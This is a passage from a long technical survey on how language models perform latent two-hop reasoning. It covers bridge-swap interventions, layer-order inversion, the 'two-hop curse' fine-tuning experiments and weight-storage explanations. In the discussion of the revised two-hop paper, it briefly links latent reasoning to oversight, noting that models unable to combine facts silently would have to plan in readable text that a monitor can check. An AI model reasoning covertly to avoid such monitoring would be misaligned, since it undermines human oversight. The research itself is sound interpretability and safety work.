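The swap would turn a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" into one with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", leaving everything else unchanged. The researchers made this swap at every position and let the pass continue, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An accidental success is less likely here than with back-patching, because the swap has to produce the particular wrong answer that follows from the new bridge, and a general disturbance would rarely turn 8 into 6.

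If the second hop is a separate lookup, the same swap should work for different relations. The researchers tested this with prompts that explicitly name the entity, such as questions about the capital, language and continent of France. Swapping "France" for "China" produced China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such relations, involving countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures involved entities that the lens had detected only weakly before the swap, so the lens may have had a poor direction for them.

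### Bridge or answer?

A successful swap could still be misleading evidence that the model works through the hops in order. The direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also swap the answers, without the model having to look up the number of legs.

Nanda describes a more interesting alternative, in which the model handles both parts of the question in parallel. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might work out separately that the question concerns something French and that it asks for a capital, then add the two together to get Paris. "France" would be just another expression of the same general Frenchness, and the model would never look up the capital of France as a second step. Swapping France for another country would still change the answer, just as it would if the model worked through the hops in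 order.

The depth at which a swap works helps distinguish these possibilities. If the bridge direction works only because it overlaps with the answer, or because both express the same general concept, swapping the bridge and swapping the answer should start to work at about the same depth. If the model does the lookups in sequence, the bridge swap should work earlier, since it has to happen before the second lookup. Gurnee and colleagues found that the bridge swap took effect earlier by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

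Nanda considers the parallel explanation unlikely on this evidence. But in a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, he found that patching the answer and patching the intermediate worked about equally well on some prompts. The 17% is a median, so the model may still answer some questions in the parallel way.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the test to longer chains in models that accept images. The researchers showed a model a national flag and asked, for example, which administrative division contains that country's capital. To answer, the model has to identify the country, then its capital, then the division. On 40 such questions, changing the country alone could redirect the final answer, as expected if the model looks up each fact in order. Changing the capital as well gave better control over the answer. If the model worked strictly in order, changing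 the country should also have changed the capital, so either the first change was incomplete or the original capital also influenced the answer by another route.

Between 30% and 46% of swaps fail in the Claude models, and these failures are harder to interpret. The model may have answered those questions directly, or the lens may have captured the bridge badly, since each lens direction corresponds to a single token and many names take several. Nanda also expects errors in the directions to matter more in interventions than in reading, because a swap may remove only part of a concept and add unrelated material. The success rates therefore don't measure the share of questions that models answer hop by hop.

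### Three results in order

The sequence is easier to see in arithmetic, because each intermediate result is a known number. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly in one pass. The steps are 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49.

The lens detected none of the three numbers in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose in the rankings together until about 71% of the way through the network, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about 8% of the depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments showed that the model depends on these results at the same depths.

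Nanda finds this result convincing, partly because the researchers found the same sequence using directions computed without the lens, from average differences between hidden states. He notes that they looked at only a sample of the layers, so the steps may overlap more than they appear to in the plot. The joint rise before the separation also fits a mixed account, in which several candidate numbers become active early and the model then settles them one after another.

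The timing matters for the late-resolution explanation. In the three-step calculation, the result of the first step ranked highest only 71% of the way through the network, and the last step finished close to the output. In the two-hop questions of Biran and colleagues, the target appeared about halfway through. The three-step calculation seems to leave much less room for another step.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

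Evidence for the parallel picture comes mainly from longer chains of facts. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-J and LLaMA 3 8B on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with two to four hops that also lists the intermediate facts. For each model, they kept only the questions where it got both the whole chain and every single fact right, which left 1,214 questions for LLaMA 3 8B and 408 for GPT-J.

The study used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity could be decoded. If the hops run in order, the first bridge should appear at the source entity's name before the answer appears at the last position. The table gives the results for LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The last column covers only questions for which both entities could be decoded.

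| Hops | First bridge appears (average layer) | Answer appears (average layer) | Questions with the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The researchers use the term "layer-order inversion" for cases where the answer appears in an earlier layer than the bridge. On average, the answer appears more than five layers after the bridge at two hops, but before it at four hops.

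In Hochman and colleagues' results for LLaMA 3.1 8B, even one lookup typically takes until about layer 5, so an answer found at layer 4 can't be the product of four lookups in a row. Either the model has some direct association with the answer, or the decoding method finds an answer that the model has not computed.

The second possibility is serious because a single chance match in a shallow layer is enough to make an answer look early. If longer chains end more often in common entities such as countries, chance matches alone could make inversion increase with the number of hops.

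When Liu and colleagues kept only the texts most similar to the question, the four-hop inversion shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. When they applied the filter within each question, it was 0.8 layers. The effect was weaker in GPT-J. Across its 42 four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge at layer 5.4 but before any bridge appeared at the last position.

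The percentages in the table also come from a minority of the two-hop and four-hop questions. Both entities were decodable in 258 of the 609 two-hop questions that LLaMA 3 8B got right, and in 116 of the 275 four-hop questions. Even so, 70% is too large a share to fit a strict order of hops, unless most of those early answers are decoding errors.

### Recall and extraction

To explain inversion, Liu and colleagues treat an answer as the combined result of several routes. For a question x, they write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes π:

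P(answer | x) = Σ P(π | x) × P(answer | π, x)

One of these routes goes through the bridges in order, and its contribution depends on every lookup succeeding. Another recalls the answer directly from the wording of the question. The hop-by-hop route may dominate on easy two-hop questions and contribute less as chains get longer.

They describe two kinds of recall. In vertical recall, the familiar kind, MLPs add facts about an entity from layer to layer. In horizontal recall, the words accumulated so far make certain later entities likely even in shallow layers, before the model has worked out the bridges. They compare this early signal to an intuition about the answer. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the information most relevant to the question and moves it to the last position.

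They tested whether the early signal matters by adding random noise to the source entity in a second run. They then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how much the probability of the right answer dropped. In GPT-J, changing shallow activations at the last few tokens lowered this probability more than changing them at the source entity, and the drop grew with the number of hops. In LLaMA 3 8B, the stronger model, the last tokens mattered much less than the source entity.

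This supports a greater role for direct recall in the weaker model. But the noisy run differs from the normal one in everything that depends on the source entity, so the damage shows only that GPT-J uses something at the last tokens. That could be an early guess at the answer or just information about the entity in the question. Liu and colleagues describe the intuition-like signal as a hypothesis, and they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

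In earlier work, models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers removed the knowledge needed for the first hop. If the removal was complete, the models can't have needed the bridge (the answer to the first hop) to answer those questions.

### Readable but unused

Most of the evidence for inversion concerns what a method can decode from a hidden state, whereas the swap experiments test what the model uses. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that the two can differ. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The lens could decode the word "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, but only the author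 task depended on it.

For 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers built a direction for each bridge without the lens, by averaging hidden states from other prompts that implied the same entity. They split each direction into a part that the lens directions could reproduce, which was roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part redirected 61% of the answers, while swapping the remainder redirected 28%, or 6% when the researchers also stopped it from changing the lens directions in later layers. A conventional probe could therefore read the bridge mostly from the remainder, which the second hop barely uses.

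An answer that Patchscopes finds at layer 4 may likewise not affect the model's output. Researchers could test this by swapping the early answer for another one at the last position and checking whether the output changes to match. Liu and colleagues did not run this test, and the Jacobian lens would be a poor tool for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that the lens's readings are informative from about 38% to 92% of the depth of Sonnet 4.5 and noisy in earlier layers. The inversions in LLaMA 3 8B occur at 13% to 18% of its depth. The swap experiments therefore do not show whether the Claude models also recall possible answers in their early layers, and the early answers in LLaMA do not contradict an orderly sequence in Claude's middle layers.

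The lens may not work on a small model either. In the forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it performed worse than the simpler logit lens at all 11 layers tested.

Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the ten most active lens directions at each position across a range of layers, sparing those for tokens that the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification was almost unaffected. If the model went directly from source to target, accuracy should have fallen less, unless the direct route runs through the same directions. But the deletion also impaired translation, summarising and answering trivia questions, so its effect is not specific to chains of facts.

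### When models skip the bridge

The route a model takes may depend on the kind of question. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) compared 12 two-step tasks on a LLaMA 3 model with 3 billion parameters. For each task, they gave the model ten examples, such as film titles paired with the director's year of birth, and then a new input. They used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result on questions where the model answered both the separate steps and the combined question correctly.

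When the task was to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers before the Spanish one. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never showed up. Across all the tasks, 82% of examples had either a strong trace of the intermediate result or almost none. Whether the intermediate result showed up was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so models can do well on a task without any visible trace of it.

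The best predictor of how strongly an intermediate result showed up was how the model represents inputs and answers. For each task, the researchers looked for one fixed vector that, added to the vector of any input, would give the vector of its answer. The better a single vector worked across the task, the weaker the trace of an intermediate result (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar figures. This may be because the model has learned some two-step relations as if they were single facts, so it can produce the answer without computing each step.

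Failing to find a trace of an intermediate result is weaker evidence than finding a clear one. The researchers searched only for the first token of each intermediate result, and the first token of a director's name may be a common forename. They got similar results with a version of Patchscopes, so it is less likely that the logit lens simply failed. Their prompts also never named the two relations, and they note that a question that spells out "the spouse of the performer" may push a model towards the two-step route.

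Researchers used patching to test whether visible intermediate results affect the model's answer. While the model was translating the opposite of one word into Spanish, they inserted a hidden state from a run that was translating the opposite of another word into German. The original answer lost most of its support and the Spanish opposite of the second word gained some, as expected if the model translates the inserted opposite. But the German opposite of the second word gained slightly more, so the inserted state also carried the other task or its finished result. The patch had less effect in examples with no visible intermediate result.

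If models use both routes, a late bridge can explain failures only on questions that a model would otherwise answer through the bridge. On those questions, the bridge is often present even when the answer is wrong. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at each task separately, they found clear traces of intermediate results even in failed examples, and little sign that these traces determine whether the model succeeds. In the failures that Liu and colleagues examined, the later entities were less often decodable in shallow layers, and the answer often did not stand out from the bridges even in deep layers. They attribute these errors to weak recall and weak extraction. But a bridge that arrives too late for the second lookup would also leave the answer weak in the deep layers, so the pattern there would look much the same under either explanation.

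## The two-hop curse: facts learned separately do not combine

Most of the evidence so far comes from real facts, and nobody knows whether the two facts needed for a question appeared on the same page of a model's training text. Balesni and colleagues could control this because they fine-tuned models on invented facts. Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

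*The Two-Hop Curse*, first released in November 2024, stated in its subtitle that models trained on A → B and B → C fail to learn A → C. The name echoes the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The researchers expected a similar failure, and their first experiments seemed to confirm it. In 2025 they revised the paper and retitled it more cautiously as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, after finding a case in which models do combine facts they learned separately.

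### Invented couples and birthplaces

The researchers made up 693 chains of two facts each. One fact is the name of a person's spouse, and the other is the city where that spouse was born. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The two-hop question is "Where was Russ's spouse born?", and Hay is the bridge between the two facts. The model saw each fact in 30 wordings, because varied wording helps a model learn the fact itself, not just one sentence. The two facts of a chain never appeared in the same training document.

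For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, once with the intermediate step written out and once without. These examples taught the models what kind of answer to give. A model could memorise these answers, for example that Russ goes with Showing, so the test used the other 243 chains, for which the models had seen only the two separate facts.

The experiment tested LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts well and could usually answer the held-out questions when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they answered immediately, they did no better than chance.

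The test conditions made it easier to answer correctly. Each prompt included 20 solved examples, and the two open models could output only words that were valid answers to some test question. The researchers also compared the models' loss on the right answers with their loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. Loss is lower when a model assigns an answer more probability, so a model that gave the right city even slightly more probability would have a lower loss on the right answers, even if it never ranked that city first. The loss on the right answers was no lower, so this measure gave no sign that the models had begun to combine the facts.

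Changing the mix of training examples didn't help either. Balesni and colleagues trained LLaMA on the full mix, on the mix without the examples with written steps, and on the single facts alone, and its immediate answers stayed at chance each time. Removing the examples with written steps also made LLaMA much worse at answering step by step.

### Storing the facts in the right order

Could the order of the layers explain this failure? In the 12-layer example, the model can't use the second fact if it lies below the layer where the bridge appears. Balesni and colleagues argue that this problem alone should cause far fewer failures than they found. Suppose each fact sits in a single layer, and that training picks the layer at random. The first fact then lies below the second about as often as above it. For a model with 32 layers, such as LLaMA 3 8B:

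P(first fact lies below second) = ½ × (1 − 1/32) ≈ 48%

If wrong order were the only obstacle, the model should answer about half of the two-hop questions, minus a small deduction for pairs of facts that share a layer.

The researchers treat 50% as a lower bound because a model may store the same fact in several places. With two randomly placed copies of each fact, the lookup fails only if both copies of the second fact lie below both copies of the first. Ignoring ties, that happens in one of six equally likely arrangements, so the model would combine about 83% of the pairs. Chance-level accuracy is far below both figures.

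But the calculation assumes that facts are spread evenly over the layers. If fine-tuning stores all new facts in the same few layers, hardly any pair will be in a usable order, and the depth explanation predicts that the model will almost always fail to combine them. This is plausible, given the early retrieval route that Hochman and colleagues found in LLaMA 3.1 8B. The argument is therefore much weaker than an experiment that controls which layers store the facts.

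Balesni and colleagues ran such an experiment on LLaMA 3 8B. They trained some layers while freezing the others, which means keeping their weights fixed:

1. Train only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts (Russ's spouse is Hay).
2. Train only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts (Hay was born in Showing).
3. Train all layers on the two-hop questions for the 450 demonstration chains.

They repeated these stages once to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned earlier. They also put a control model through the same stages with all its layers trainable. In the model with restricted layers, the bridge should become available in the lower layers, with the second fact stored above it and another eight layers available to produce the answer. That model still failed to answer the held-out questions without written steps.

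A second intervention tried to make the model find the bridge. The researchers added a term to the training loss that depends on one hidden state, the output of layer 10 at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge:

total loss = usual text loss + c × bridge loss

In one version, the bridge loss was low if applying the model's final conversion into token probabilities to this hidden state gave the bridge's name. In the other, it was low if the hidden state resembled the vector that represents the name as input to the bottom layer. The constant c sets the weight of the extra term, and the researchers tried several values.

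Neither version improved the immediate answers. The bridge loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the held-out ones, so the model had memorised the bridges it was trained on without learning to find new ones. The researchers wanted to know what happens when layer 10 represents the right bridge, but it never did on the held-out questions, so the result is hard to use as evidence against any explanation of the second hop.

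The storage experiment is more informative because accuracy stayed at chance even when the facts were stored in the right order of layers. At least in this model, depth therefore can't be the only reason these newly learned facts fail to combine, though it may still be one of several obstacles. The experiment controlled only which weights changed. It did not guarantee that "Hay" reached the right position in a form that layers 12 to 24 could use. In the first version of the paper, the researchers suspected this kind of mismatch between the bridge as an output and the bridge as an input.

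### Facts from the same document

The models did better when the two facts appeared together, either in one training document or in the prompt. Success with a shared document is hard to interpret, because a model that has read about Russ, Hay and Showing in one passage might link Russ directly to Showing, much as it might link "Imagine" to Yoko Ono.

Balesni and colleagues put other material between the two facts to try to make such links less useful. Sentences about the couple's height and climbing trips made little difference to LLaMA 3 8B. Adding the facts about three other couples to the document lowered accuracy, but it stayed above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still lower than for random answers.

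In the discussion of the researchers' forum post, a reader objected that even the result with three other couples may come from association. Such a document mentions four birthplaces, so a model that remembered it perfectly, but not who was born where, would be right 25% of the time by guessing among the four. That is much higher than chance over all the cities in the dataset, and higher than the paper's average accuracy of about 5%. The researchers accepted the point, agreed that same-document success probably doesn't count as true reasoning, and wished they had included this comparison.

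The reader then repeated the experiment and got about 25% with one random seed. Guessing among the four cities would also give 25%, so the result is weaker evidence of two-hop reasoning than it first seemed. A better test, also suggested in the discussion, is whether the model names the right city more often than the wrong ones from the same document.

### Facts in the prompt

When both facts are in the prompt, attention can read them in any layer, so the order in which the weights store facts no longer matters. If storing facts in the wrong order were the main difficulty with two-hop questions, models should easily combine facts given in the prompt.

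Combining two facts stated in the prompt is easy for models only when the prompt contains no other facts of the same kind. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, gave LLaMA 2 7B short texts with made-up names. One template states that A is a species in the genus B and that B belongs to the family C, then asks for A's family. The model did well with a single chain. Adding one unrelated chain of the same form cut the probability of the right answer by about half on every topic they tried. The model gave the final entity of the other chain about the same probability, so it seemed to pick out the possible answers but not the one that belonged to A. LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also failed when the prompt contained distracting chains.

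Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to find out what a model has to learn here. Each prompt contained five chains of arbitrary symbols. After about 400 training steps, the model was guessing among the five final entities. Around step 800 its accuracy jumped, and it soon answered almost every question correctly.

The network makes its early guesses by adding up the second entities of the facts in the prompt and subtracting the first ones. Each bridge appears once as a second entity and once as a first entity, so the bridges cancel out and only the final entities remain. These are the possible answers, and the network finds them without following any of the chains.

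The later method follows the right chain, one step per layer:

1. In layer 1, the second entity of each fact copies the first. The position of B now also holds A, and the position of C also holds B.
2. In layer 2, the A at the end of the prompt looks for a position that holds A as a copy. It finds B and copies it.
3. In layer 3, it looks for a position that holds B as a copy, finds C, and outputs it.

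With this method, a chain of k hops needs k + 1 layers. Attention does all the computation, and skipping the MLPs made almost no difference to accuracy. By contrast, when a model answers questions about stored facts, MLPs do much of the recall.

LLaMA 2 7B has 32 layers, far more than the method requires. Guo and colleagues predicted that a little training would switch it from guessing to following the chain, and that the new method would work for any number of distracting chains. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each. Afterwards it gave the right answer a high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. In this case, at least, the model originally failed because it had not learned to apply the method.

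Ordinary pretraining may teach this procedure only slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of general text. The prompt gives three birth years and three statements that link people born in the same year, so answering takes two hops and guessing is right 33.3% of the time. Only the largest transformers did clearly better than guessing, with about 50% accuracy, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. In a separate one-hop task, the models only had to recall a birth year stated directly in the prompt. Adding the link was enough to make nearly all of them fail.

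### One invented fact and one natural fact

In the revised paper's final experiment, the first fact is still invented, but it now connects a made-up entity to a real bridge entity. The second fact is something the model learned about that bridge entity in pretraining, such as its year of discovery. Balesni and colleagues never showed the model the two facts together.

Without written steps, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly on average, though accuracy varied widely between categories. A direct link from source to answer can't explain this, because the source did not exist before the experiment and the fine-tuning data never paired the two. The researchers conclude that models can do latent two-hop reasoning.

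To judge how good 20% is, we need to know how many questions the model could have answered. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the natural ones. It can have known both facts for at most 65% of the questions and for at least 64% (99 + 65 − 100). So even a model that always combined what it knew would score around 64%, apart from lucky guesses. Measured against that ceiling:

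20% ÷ 64% ≈ 31%

The model therefore combined the facts in roughly 30% of cases where it knew both. That is much better than the complete failure with two invented facts, but below the 50% that random storage order would allow.

The design with one new and one old fact goes back to *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), which tested the new fact as either hop. In one dataset, the new fact is the first hop. The model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then asked what language people in John Doe's city speak. In the other, the new fact is the second hop. The model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and is then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. OLMo 7B, an open model with 32 layers, improved at both kinds of question after training on the new facts alone.

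Feng and colleagues then froze some layers during training, so the model had to store the new facts in the others. They ranked all possible answers by probability and recorded the average rank of the right one, where 0 is the top. This measure is more lenient than accuracy.

| Frozen layers | New fact is the first hop | New fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
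| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model could recall the new facts on their own whichever group of layers was trained. But it could hardly use a fact as the first hop if only the last eight layers were trained on it, or as the second hop if only the first 24 were. The depth explanation predicts this pattern. Training only the upper layers on the new facts even improved their use as second hops, from an average rank of 1.80 to 0.50.

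The two freezing experiments are compatible. The OLMo results show that a model can't use a fact stored in the wrong place to answer a two-hop question, and the LLaMA results show that two new facts can be in the right places and still not combine. The right order would then be necessary for an answer through the bridge, but not sufficient.

### Why the claim became narrower

In the conclusion of the 2024 version, Balesni and colleagues suggested that latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited in current models. They saw a possible benefit for safety, because a model that can't combine facts silently would have to plan in text that people can read. The revised paper still reports complete failure with two invented facts, but the researchers no longer infer from this setup that latent reasoning in general is limited.

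The researchers now warn that two-hop tests can mislead in both directions. Models may answer questions about real facts only because those facts appeared together in pretraining, and they may fail on invented facts only because a short round of fine-tuning is so unlike the way they normally learn. The researchers also doubt that two-hop questions are a good guide to whether people can oversee AI agents. They would rather test oversight directly, by letting agents carry out tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning. Newer results on real facts are also evidence against a general curse. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro gets 60% of two-hop questions right without writing out any reasoning.

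Balesni and colleagues say they have no good explanation for why a new fact combines with an old one when two new facts don't combine with each other. One of their guesses is that the bridge entity must appear in many training facts, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the entity being asked about. Tokyo appears in many real facts, while Hay appears in only two invented ones.

Another possibility is that a model needs practice using a particular fact in a chain. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on questions about invented people, such as "Who is the boss of Bob's mother?" The models could answer a new two-hop question only if its first fact had been the first hop in some other two-hop question, and its second fact had been the second hop in one. In the couples experiment, the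 held-out facts had never appeared in any two-hop question, so by this rule the models had to fail.

Johnston and colleagues think the models have to learn each fact twice, once for each position in the chain. They tested this by estimating how much information models of different sizes had stored. Earlier work had put the limit at about 2 bits per parameter. The estimates for immediate answers stayed near that limit if each fact was counted twice, while counting each fact once fitted better when the models wrote out steps. We would expect this from the one-way rule, since a single copy is enough only if the model can return to it for the second hop. But the evidence is indirect. The models reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and the researchers could not find the bridge in the hidden states with trained probes.

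The need for practice in both positions also doesn't fit the experiment with natural facts. The model may well have used the natural fact as a second hop during pretraining, but it saw the invented fact only on its own. A researcher on the small-transformer study pointed this out in the forum discussion and concluded that natural and invented facts must differ in some further way.

Feng and colleagues created a similar case with an invented second hop. They assigned a random animal to each of several real cities and made up two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe "dax" Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. After training on both kinds of statement for 80 people, the model could infer a new person's animal after learning their city. It did not need to practice using the new first fact, because it had already learned the step from city to animal.

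The order of the training data mattered. The model generalised well if it learned the people's cities first, or cities and animals mixed together, but much less well if it learned all the animals first. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to look up a stored fact when it is trained on a consequence of something it already knows, but can only memorise the consequence if that comes first. Balesni and colleagues tried a similar ordering with fully invented facts, teaching the single facts before the two-hop examples, and report that it did not help.

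Whenever pretrained models combined separately learned facts, the bridge was a real entity they already knew well, which supports the idea that familiarity with the bridge matters. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the small transformers were trained on about 20 different facts involving each person and still could not use a second fact that had appeared only on its own. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports the same failure in another small model, even though its lower layers had identified the bridge correctly. Researchers have since tried to get around this failure by changing the network. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, for example, Zhang and Chen (2026) pass the bridge through the same layers a second time, as if it were a new token.

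## Why the second hop often cannot use the first hop's result

In several of the experiments so far, a model finds the bridge entity and stores the second fact but still can't combine them. One of the two main explanations is that the second fact is stored too early in the network. In the 12-layer example, Lennon emerges at layer 7, but only layer 5 stores the fact about his spouse.

The other problem is that the first hop's result can be in a form the second hop can't use. Suppose layer 9 stores the second fact, which the model learned from sentences containing the name "John Lennon". Layer 9 then responds to the hidden state that forms when the model reads this name. The first hop may produce a state at layer 7 that is enough to make the model output "Lennon" but is too different from that hidden state for layer 9 to respond to it.

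### A second copy of each fact

The clearest evidence on storage comes from small models trained from scratch. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) made up 2,000 entities and gave each 20 random facts. Every entity and relation was a single token, so a two-hop question was three tokens long. In this format, the "Imagine" question would read "Imagine, performer, spouse".

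The training data contained all 40,000 facts on their own, plus two-hop questions that used only 95% of them. In this section, a fact is "practised" if those questions used it and "unpractised" if it appeared only on its own.

In one run, an 8-layer model fitted more than 99% of its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. After about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them correctly, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. The model never improved on questions about unpractised facts, even after 2 million steps.

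To see how the model finds its answers, the researchers replaced single hidden states with states from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. They also decoded the states with the logit lens. After grokking, the model works in two stages:

1. Layers 1 to 5 look up the first fact at the position of the first relation, which then holds the bridge. The position of the second relation just keeps that relation for later.
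2. Layers 6 to 8 combine the bridge with the second relation, look up the second fact and produce the target.

At the start of grokking, the bridge entity was already present after layer 5 but had very little influence on the answer. During the long training that followed, the model learned the second hop.

Each stage needs its own store of facts. The lower layers hold all the single facts, and the upper layers hold another copy of those that occur as second hops. This takes less storage than memorising the answers to two-hop questions. The run above had 273,600 two-hop training questions, or 7.2 for every practised fact. A model that memorised their answers would have to store about 314,000 items, including the single facts, whereas the two-stage method needs at most 80,000. Wang and colleagues think this is why the model eventually switches from memorising to the two-stage method. As they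 expected, it switched sooner when they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours more efficient solutions. The two copies also fit the estimate by Johnston and colleagues that models store each fact twice if they have to answer without written steps.

Nothing in training rewards the model for copying an unpractised fact into the upper layers, so those layers never learn it. The researchers checked that the correct bridge was present after layer 5 on these questions too, which is early enough for the second hop, but the remaining layers don't contain the fact the question asks for.

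A second task, comparing two entities on an attribute such as age, supports this explanation. It also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once and leave only the comparison to the upper layers. The model succeeded here even with facts it had seen only on their own, so it can reason with such facts as long as it doesn't have to look them up in the upper layers.

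*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports a more targeted test. For some of the practised facts, the researchers removed only the training questions that used them as the second hop. The model still saw these facts in other roles, but it failed new questions that needed them as second hops. The more often a remaining fact had been a second hop in training, the earlier the model learned to use it in new questions.

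### One bridge state, two outcomes

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses almost the same data but also mixes the two kinds of fact within a question. This gives four types of new question:

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect accuracy |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% after further training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Almost zero |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Almost zero |

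This model needs practice with only the second fact, but Johnston and colleagues found that their models needed practice with both.

The first and third rows let us tell whether the upper layers lack the second fact or can't read the form of the bridge. Attention only reads earlier positions, so the hidden state at the first relation can't depend on which relation comes next. The state that represents Lennon is therefore identical in "Imagine, performer, spouse" and "Imagine, performer, birthplace". If the model has practised Lennon's birthplace but not his spouse, it will answer the birthplace question and fail the spouse question. The upper layers can evidently read this state, so they fail the spouse question because they lack the fact.

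The study also explains why training on single facts doesn't put them in the upper layers. When the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers have found the answer by layer 5 and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers get no practice in looking up facts. The researchers showed that the lookup happens early by predicting the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 with a single linear formula, which worked almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions. When they blocked attention in layers 6 to 8, the model could still recall nearly all single facts, but its accuracy on two-hop questions dropped almost to zero.

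If so, training the upper layers to do the lookup should help. The researchers took the hidden states that represent entities and relations at layer 5, fed them in pairs into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to output the correct answer for each unpractised fact. The training used no additional two-hop questions, but it greatly improved accuracy on the two types of question that had failed.

Another remedy is to give the upper layers the same weights as the lower ones. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer model whose last four layers were a copy of its first four, so the upper half could look up any fact that the lower half could. The model learned to combine unpractised facts, though much more slowly than practised ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* calls this arrangement recurrent-style training, because the four layers' output passes through them again. Accuracy rose to 97%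 when only the second fact was unpractised and to 84% when both were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

Sharing weights changes the form of the bridge as well as the storage of facts. The researchers compared the bridge's hidden state at layer 5 of a two-hop question with the state at layer 1 when the entity's name is in the input. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.81 in the model with shared weights and about zero in the standard model. The success of shared weights therefore doesn't show which of the two changes matters. The standard model still combined practised facts perfectly, so a bridge doesn't have to resemble the entity's name if the layers above have learned to use it in another form.

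### Fit for output, unfit for input

In the couples experiment, LLaMA 3 8B failed to combine the two facts even when they were in the right layers. Balesni and colleagues conjecture that the first hop produces its result in a form the second hop can't use. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, training rewards any hidden state that makes it output "Hay". When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns a lookup that starts from the hidden state produced by reading "Hay". Training on these facts doesn't require the two hidden states to be similar.

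A mathematical result describes a related gap. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed how gradient descent changes a one-layer transformer that learns A → B and B → C in separate sequences. Write A ⇝ C for the combined statement, and M for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Under certain assumptions, as training continues:

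- p(B | A →) approaches 1
- p(C | B →) approaches 1
- p(C | A ⇝) stays at or below 1/M

The model learns both facts almost perfectly but does no better than random guessing on their combination. In this simplified model, the answer depends on a table of weights from each input token to each output token. Training on A → B raises the weight from A to B, and training on B → C raises the weight from B to C, but neither raises the weight from A to C. Zhu and colleagues call this property intransitivity.

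The theorem concerns a network that can't do two lookups in a row. It shows that learning the facts linking A to B and B to C doesn't automatically create a direct link from A to C, but it doesn't establish whether a deeper network could find C by first looking up B.

### The identity bridge

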